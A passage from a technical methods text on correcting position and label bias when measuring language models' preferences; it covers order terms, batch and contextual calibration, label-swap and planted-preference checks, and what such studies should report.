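An order term can't recover information that the answers don't contain. One judge in the same data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, chose the first response more than 99% of the time on pairs it judged in both orders. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the order term. As in other cases where a model almost always chooses the same position, this alone doesn't show that the model is indifferent between the responses.

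### The order term in *AI Revealed Preferences*

Wang and colleagues used the joint fit for their 20 models. Each model chose between the two items in 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of occupational tasks, with the A/B order randomised. Randomising the order was not enough on its own because each question appeared in only nine pairs, so about 18% of the questions would be in the same position at least seven times by chance. Without an order term, a strong pull toward A or B would raise or lower those questions' utilities.

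They fitted the order term separately for questions and tasks, and the results support doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pull of 1.6 log-odds toward the second option for questions and 1.1 toward the first for tasks. DeepSeek V3 had a pull of 2.2 toward the second option for questions but almost none for tasks. The fits don't show whether the pull was constant within each set.

Preference strength, the average distance of the choice probabilities from 50%, excludes the order term, but cycles are counted in the raw choices, so a strong pull can increase the count. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles among the questions (correlation −0.67). Excluding the six models whose pull was at least 1.15 in log-odds, enough to turn indifference into a 76 to 24 split, weakened this correlation only to −0.60. However, the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant.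 For the occupational tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strongly biased weak models may have inflated the trend for tasks, but they prefer the results for all 20 models because they regard cycles as incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if coherence describes a model's behaviour, but cycles caused by the order of the options don't show that its values conflict. Excluding seven models leaves only 13, so the weaker correlation doesn't rule out a real trend. A more direct test would be to simulate choices from the fitted utilities and order term, then check whether the model's actual choices contain more cycles than the simulated ones.

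The results on preference strength are less vulnerable to this problem. Strength rose with capability for both questions (r = 0.51) and tasks (r = 0.55) after the order term was removed. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive, but they pooled answers from both orders. A weaker label pull in larger models could therefore account for some of the increase, even if the preferences stayed the same.

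### The order term in *LLMAdBench*

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, fitted an order term to choices that allow ties. For 258 conversations, they inserted the same advertisement at one of four places in a chatbot's answer, then had people and eight judge models compare the versions two at a time. The advertisement was marked as sponsored in one condition and unmarked in the other. The judges answered A, B or Tie.

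Their model gives each place in the answer a positive strength v. The probabilities of A, B and Tie are in the ratio

v(A)·exp(δ) : v(B) : ν·√[v(A)·v(B)·exp(δ)]

Here ν controls how common ties are, and δ is the order term. Dividing the first part by the second and taking the logarithm gives log v(A) − log v(B) + δ. The logarithms of the strengths are therefore utilities, and δ corresponds to b.

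The table gives the results for overall preference. The last two columns show how often a judge's verdict was inconsistent when the versions swapped places.

| Judge | δ, marked | δ, unmarked | Inconsistent, marked | Inconsistent, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 13% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.19 | −0.10 | 15% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.19 | −0.28 | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.59 | −0.67 | 24% | 27% |
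| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.87 | −0.76 | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.47 | 32% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.58 | −0.53 | 33% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.80 | −0.65 | 40% | 45% |

Most of the judges leaned toward Version B. Gemini's δ of −0.87 means B was about 2.4 times as likely as A to win between equally good placements. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose δ intervals included zero in both conditions, yet 23% of its verdicts on unmarked advertisements were inconsistent. A bias toward A on some pairs and toward B on others could cause this inconsistency while canceling out in δ, but so could random variation between runs. Repeating identical prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

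These values probably understate the pull in a typical comparison. The model fits one strength per placement across all 258 conversations, so it treats differences between conversations as noise, which tends to shrink both δ and the differences between placements. For the same reason, δ is not directly comparable with the order terms from Wang and colleagues, who fitted a utility for every question and task.

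### Cycles that remain after balancing

Balancing the order doesn't remove every cycle. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), switching positions reduced non-transitive judgments by 17% to 44% for stronger judges. But GPT-4 Turbo still made some non-transitive judgments on instructions it judged consistently. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, so a reduction in one is not evidence of a reduction in the other.

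*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models' assumption that inconsistent choices are random noise around a single ranking. After controls, preferences were significantly intransitive (p < 0.01) for every combination of model and dataset. If this inconsistency is real, a single utility scale will misrepresent some of a language model's choices even if the researcher completely removes its bias toward certain answer labels.

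## Checking a correction when there is no right answer

Most of the evidence for calibration comes from questions with an answer key, where a researcher applies the correction and keeps it if accuracy rises. In most of the test sets, each answer is correct equally often, which is also when batch calibration (BC) works best. A preference study has no answer key and no guarantee of balance, so success in classification is weak evidence that a correction has recovered a model's preferences. The researcher needs other tests, designed so that the correct result is known in advance.

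### Bias that accuracy misses

Even in classification, accuracy doesn't fully show how well a correction has removed label bias. Reif and Schwartz (*Beyond Performance*, 2024) measured this bias directly in ten open models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They point out that a correction can raise accuracy and still leave much of the bias in place, or remove most of the bias without changing accuracy.

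They used two measures. The relative standard deviation (RSD) is the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on the different classes, divided by its overall accuracy. To compute the BiasScore, they average each label's probability over held-out questions with the same correct answer, then average the results across those groups. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and an even split. Averaging within the groups first prevents a surplus of questions whose correct answer is Yes from looking like a bias toward Yes.

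BiasScore and RSD can differ sharply. Suppose a model gives Yes 55% and No 45% on every question in a balanced set. Its BiasScore is only 0.05. But it always answers Yes, so its accuracy is 100% on one class and 0% on the other, and its RSD is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

With at most two solved examples in the prompt, the Llama 2 models had an RSD of 0.6 or more, and the base versions were around 0.9. Eight examples lowered it to about 0.4, and further examples hardly helped. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it made the instruction-tuned models substantially more biased. Domain-context calibration often helped when the prompt had few examples, but it mostly failed in tuned models given eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that "N/A" and random words are poor calibration inputs for tuned models because instruction tuning rarely includes such text.

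Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the solved examples already in the prompt. The researcher removes one example, asks the model to label it using the others, and repeats this for each example. The researcher then averages the probabilities over examples with the same correct label, averages those results across labels, and divides by the final average as in CC. With 8 or 16 examples, this beat CC and DC by a wide margin on performance and on both bias measures, although considerable RSD remained.

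Both measures and the new method need correct labels. Preference prompts usually have no solved examples, and adding some would suggest to the model what it should prefer. Calibrating on natural questions and balancing them before averaging are still possible, because polarity pairs balance the questions without an answer key.

These models date from 2023, but newer results are also evidence against using content-free inputs. Guo and Yuan extended their experiments to news stories with four possible labels, using seven models and twelve sets of label words. In 894 cases, a model gave at least 70% of the stories the same label. BC fixed 824 of these cases and CC fixed 49. A fix could also stop working as more solved examples were added to the prompt. In one model, CC kept "positive" and "negative" roughly balanced with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model again labelled everything "positive".

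### Identical options

As with flip rates, the researcher should first repeat some identical prompts to measure random variation. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did this in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, an audit of decision models, which choose from fixed options instead of writing text, and of ordinary language models for comparison. Rerunning ten configurations with the questions in a different order changed 0.52% of about 1.19 million decisions, and up to 4.2% in the least stable model. A 1% change after a label swap could therefore be noise in one model and a real effect in another.

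The simplest check is to put the same text under both labels, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios. The corrected log-odds should then be zero. The texts should be outcomes from the study that were not used to estimate the label pull b. Otherwise, the corrected log-odds will average zero because the researcher subtracted the average of those same log-odds.

A correction passes if the corrected values cluster around zero and their spread is small compared with the preferences the study reports. If they cluster around 0.8, either the correction has left a bias of 0.8 or the model tends to break ties in one direction. If they average zero but range from −2 to 2, the constant is right on average but wrong for many individual items.

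Passing this check doesn't always show that a correction works. A full label swap always passes, because exchanging the labels of two identical options produces the same prompt, so half the difference between the two results is zero however strongly the model favors one label. A correction that erased every preference would also pass. The check doesn't suit Yes/No comparisons, since No is the right answer to "Is this outcome better than itself?".

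### Swapped labels on held-out questions

For questions with two different options, the researcher can estimate the pull on half of the questions and test it on the rest. Call the estimate b̂. Each held-out question appears in both label orders, and the researcher subtracts b̂ from the log-odds of A each time. The corrected log-odds of outcome x are then

x labelled A: d + b − b̂

x labelled B: d − b + b̂

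Half the difference between these readings is b − b̂, the pull that the correction left in that question. If the readings are 1.1 and 0.3, the preference is their average, 0.7, and the leftover pull is 0.4. The correction passes if the leftover pulls centre on zero and the preferred outcome changes in few questions. If most of the pulls have the same sign, b̂ is off and the researcher should estimate it again. If they scatter widely in both directions, every question needs a swap.

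The held-out questions must cover every type of question in the study. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Their 960 prompts varied the order of the options, their labels, the larger sum, the scenario and the deadline by which the choice should pay off. Without a deadline, their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the same option in both orders in 92% of prompt pairs. With a deadline of six months or ten years, it did so in 100%. With deadlines of one, two and five years, the figures were 6%, 0% and 6%, because the model nearly always took whichever option came first. A check using only prompts without a deadline would have missed this order effect.

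As with position locks, averaging the two readings can hide a failure. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models 1,508 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Qwen3.5-9B answered Yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second, an average of 0.50. For gpt-oss-20B the two figures were 0.826 and 0.807, so its average of 0.816 is a much better measure of its judgment.

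Passing in one question format doesn't guarantee passing in another. Von, a small model designed so that the order of options cannot affect its choices, never changed its answer when multiple-choice options swapped places. But on the Yes/No questions about sentences, its probability still differed by 0.152 between the two orders.

### Other label sets

Replacing A and B with X and Y, or with 1 and 2, should leave a real preference unchanged. The researcher estimates the prior again for each label set and compares the corrected preferences question by question. The correction passes if the model prefers the same outcomes at similar strengths under each label set. If the preferences change with the labels, the correction has missed part of the label prior or the labels affect how the model reads the options.

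Rios-Sialer and colleagues balanced two sets of 500 A/B questions, separate from the 960 prompts, across two orders and seven label schemes. Pooling the schemes lets their biases partly cancel, but checking the correction requires separate results for each scheme. They did compare a/b with x/y in the 30-model experiment. Most models almost always kept their choice when the labels changed at deadlines of six months and ten years, while several model families were less stable at one to five years. The labels had a negligible effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, even at the deadlines where it followed the order of the options, so a model can keep its choice when the labels change and still switch when the options are reordered.

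Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested the effects of label and position separately in five decision models. They used items from a test of social bias, each with a short scene, a question such as who uses drugs, and three options: poor people, rich people, or an answer such as "Can't answer". They kept the option texts in place and changed the labels. In one version, they swapped the letters of the two groups. In another, they replaced the letters with the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown", each matching its option. The last column shows a separate test, in which they swapped the first two option texts and kept the letters in place.

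| Model | Same choice, letters exchanged | Same choice, words as labels | Choice changed, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 99.8% | at least 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Clef-flash | 96.9% | 96.6% | 3.2% |
| Clef | 92.5% | 91.6% | 9.5% |
| Laya | 91.3% | 77.8% | 28.8% |

Swapping the letters changed 7.5% of Clef's choices, close to the 9.5% changed by moving the options. The paper concludes that letters cause most of the instability in the two Clef models, while position causes most of Laya's. The conclusion about Clef is plausible, but similar totals don't show that both tests changed the choices on the same questions, and the letter swap was tested with only one order of options.

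With words as replacement labels, Laya's rate of choosing the "unknown" option on ambiguous questions rose from 1.25% to 14.34%, even though each word only repeated its own option and so added no information. The labels used for this check should therefore have as little meaning as possible. Otherwise, a failure may come from the new labels rather than the correction.

### A planted preference

A correction that shrank every preference to zero would pass all the checks above. To test whether preferences survive the correction, the researcher can instruct the model to express known ones. The prompt might assign points to 100 invented policies and tell the model to approve of those with positive points, more firmly when the points are higher. The researcher then runs the whole procedure, including a new estimate of the prior, because Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections often fail to transfer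 between prompts. The corrected log-odds should recover the sign and order of the assigned points. This test complements the one by Ok and colleagues, who added a known bias toward a letter to stored scores.

At least one planted preference should be lopsided, because BC removes the average preference along with the pull. Suppose the instruction gives the model preferences of 4 for 45 policies, 1 for another 45 and −3 for the remaining ten. The average is 1.95. When BC subtracts it, the 45 slight approvals become disapprovals of −0.95, and the number of approved policies falls from 90 to 45.

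The planted preferences also need to vary in strength. If all 90 approvals were 3 and all ten disapprovals were −3, BC would subtract the average, 2.4, from every score and leave the approvals at 0.6. The count would still be right, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that BC is safe for lopsided lists.

When the planted preference doesn't come back, the model may have misread the instruction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models something much like a planted preference when they told them to choose the option with the greatest benefit by a deadline. With deadlines of one to five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time, and Claude Opus 4.7 always chose it. Qwen3-4B, an earlier version of their main model, chose the ten-year payment in 92% of prompts with a five-year deadline, and gave the same answer in both orders in 83% of pairs. Order explains little of that error, and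 no label correction would fix it. The researcher should therefore confirm that the model has taken up the planted preference, for instance by having it answer in its own words. Huang found that such answers agree well with ratings.

### Changing the share of Yes answers

A researcher can use factual questions to test how lopsided a list may be before a correction does harm. The researcher takes Yes/No questions with known answers, in the same format as the study, and draws sets in which 50%, 70% and 90% of the correct answers are Yes. The researcher then re-estimates each correction on each set.

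Plain accuracy is the wrong score here because a bias toward Yes raises it when most of the correct answers are Yes. Class-averaged accuracy is better. It is the mean of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes and the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is No. The table shows both scores for a hypothetical model with a bias of 1 toward Yes in its log-odds. Without the bias, its log-odds would be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, around a mean of 2 when Yes is correct and −2 when No is correct.

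| Correct answers that are Yes | BC subtracts | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, BC | Class-averaged, uncorrected | Class-averaged, BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 81% | 84% | 81% | 84% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 86% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 91% | 62% | 81% | 77% |

Subtracting the true pull of 1 would give 84% on both scores in every row. In the 90% Yes row, this would lower plain accuracy from 91% to 84%, so the correction would look harmful by that score even though it is exact.

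On the class-averaged score, BC begins to hurt when its error exceeds the original pull. If p is the share of Yes answers and m is the average size of the log-odds without the pull, this happens when

|2p − 1| × m > |b|

With m = 2 and b = 1, the limit is 75% Yes. With m = 4, it is 62.5%, so BC tolerates less imbalance when the model's answers are firm and the pull is weak. CC doesn't use the batch, so its estimate should stay the same across the sets. DC's estimate may change a little, because the questions' vocabulary can change with the mix.

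The published experiments only partly answer this question. Zhang and colleagues warn that their correction lowers accuracy when the mix of correct labels is extreme. Reif and Schwartz varied the mix of labels among the solved examples, not among the questions. On 197 two-label tasks with eight examples, bias and performance hardly changed until the rarer label had one example or none. This result doesn't apply to BC, because BC's estimate comes from the questions. In Guo and Yuan's two-label experiments, each label was correct equally often, so BC's success there doesn't show how it performs when one label is correct much more often than the other.

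To apply the limit to a preference study, the researcher can use polarity pairs to estimate the share of items the model approves of. The limit from factual questions is only a rough guide, because the model may answer them more firmly than questions about approval.

### Batch calibration as a probe

Guo and Yuan use BC to locate a bias but don't recommend it as a way to correct one. Three of their five main models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right. In 36 of their 45 cases, subtracting the batch average restored both accuracy and balance, and the bias in those cases amounted to a single offset shared by all the questions.

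In 33 of the 45 cases, the model already leaned in the same direction as the offset without any solved examples. With the item also removed, leaving only the answer slot, the direction matched in 28 of the 37 testable cases. Most of these leans therefore seem to come from the label words themselves. With four labels, the starting lean predicted the final one much less well, matching it in 144 of 435 cases.

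A correction to the log-odds may also fail to change what a model writes. When Guo and Yuan inserted the CC correction into the diffusion models' writing process, it cleanly repaired only four of 96 conditions, although some of the 96 had needed no repair. One model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the items, depending on the number of examples, while its log-odds from a single pass classified 65% to 94% of the same items correctly. This is another reason to check log-odds against written answers.

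A preference study can adapt this probe by using the label swap in place of accuracy. For each question, the log-odds of A are d + b in one form and −d + b in the other. If preferences and pulls are unrelated across the questions, then

covariance of the two forms = variance of b − variance of d

Subtracting the batch average from each form doesn't change the covariance. If the covariance is clearly negative, most of the variation left after BC comes from preference. If it is positive, most of the variation comes from a pull that differs between questions, and BC has balanced the labels without revealing the preferences. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the variances of the preference and the pull may be equal or both small.

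### What to report

A paper on calibrated preferences should state:

- the model version, access route, reasoning setting and temperature, with the full prompt, the label set and the order of the options
- the tokens behind each label's probability and the probability left on other tokens, or the number of samples and the rule for reading a letter from a reply
- the inputs behind the prior, the kind of average, and the assumption that sets the zero point
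- the estimated pull and its spread, separately for each type of question
- the raw and corrected results side by side, with the number of items whose preferred answer changed
- the result of every check, including failures, and how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same

Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of stability with every overall score, such as the share of items whose answer changes when the options are swapped. Studies that offer a neutral option should also report how often models choose it and how they divide the remaining probability among the other options. Jev, a commercial decision model, chose the neutral option on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions in the social-bias test, so its bias scores were close to zero. But the small probability it gave to the named groups leaned toward the stereotype in all eleven categories of the test.
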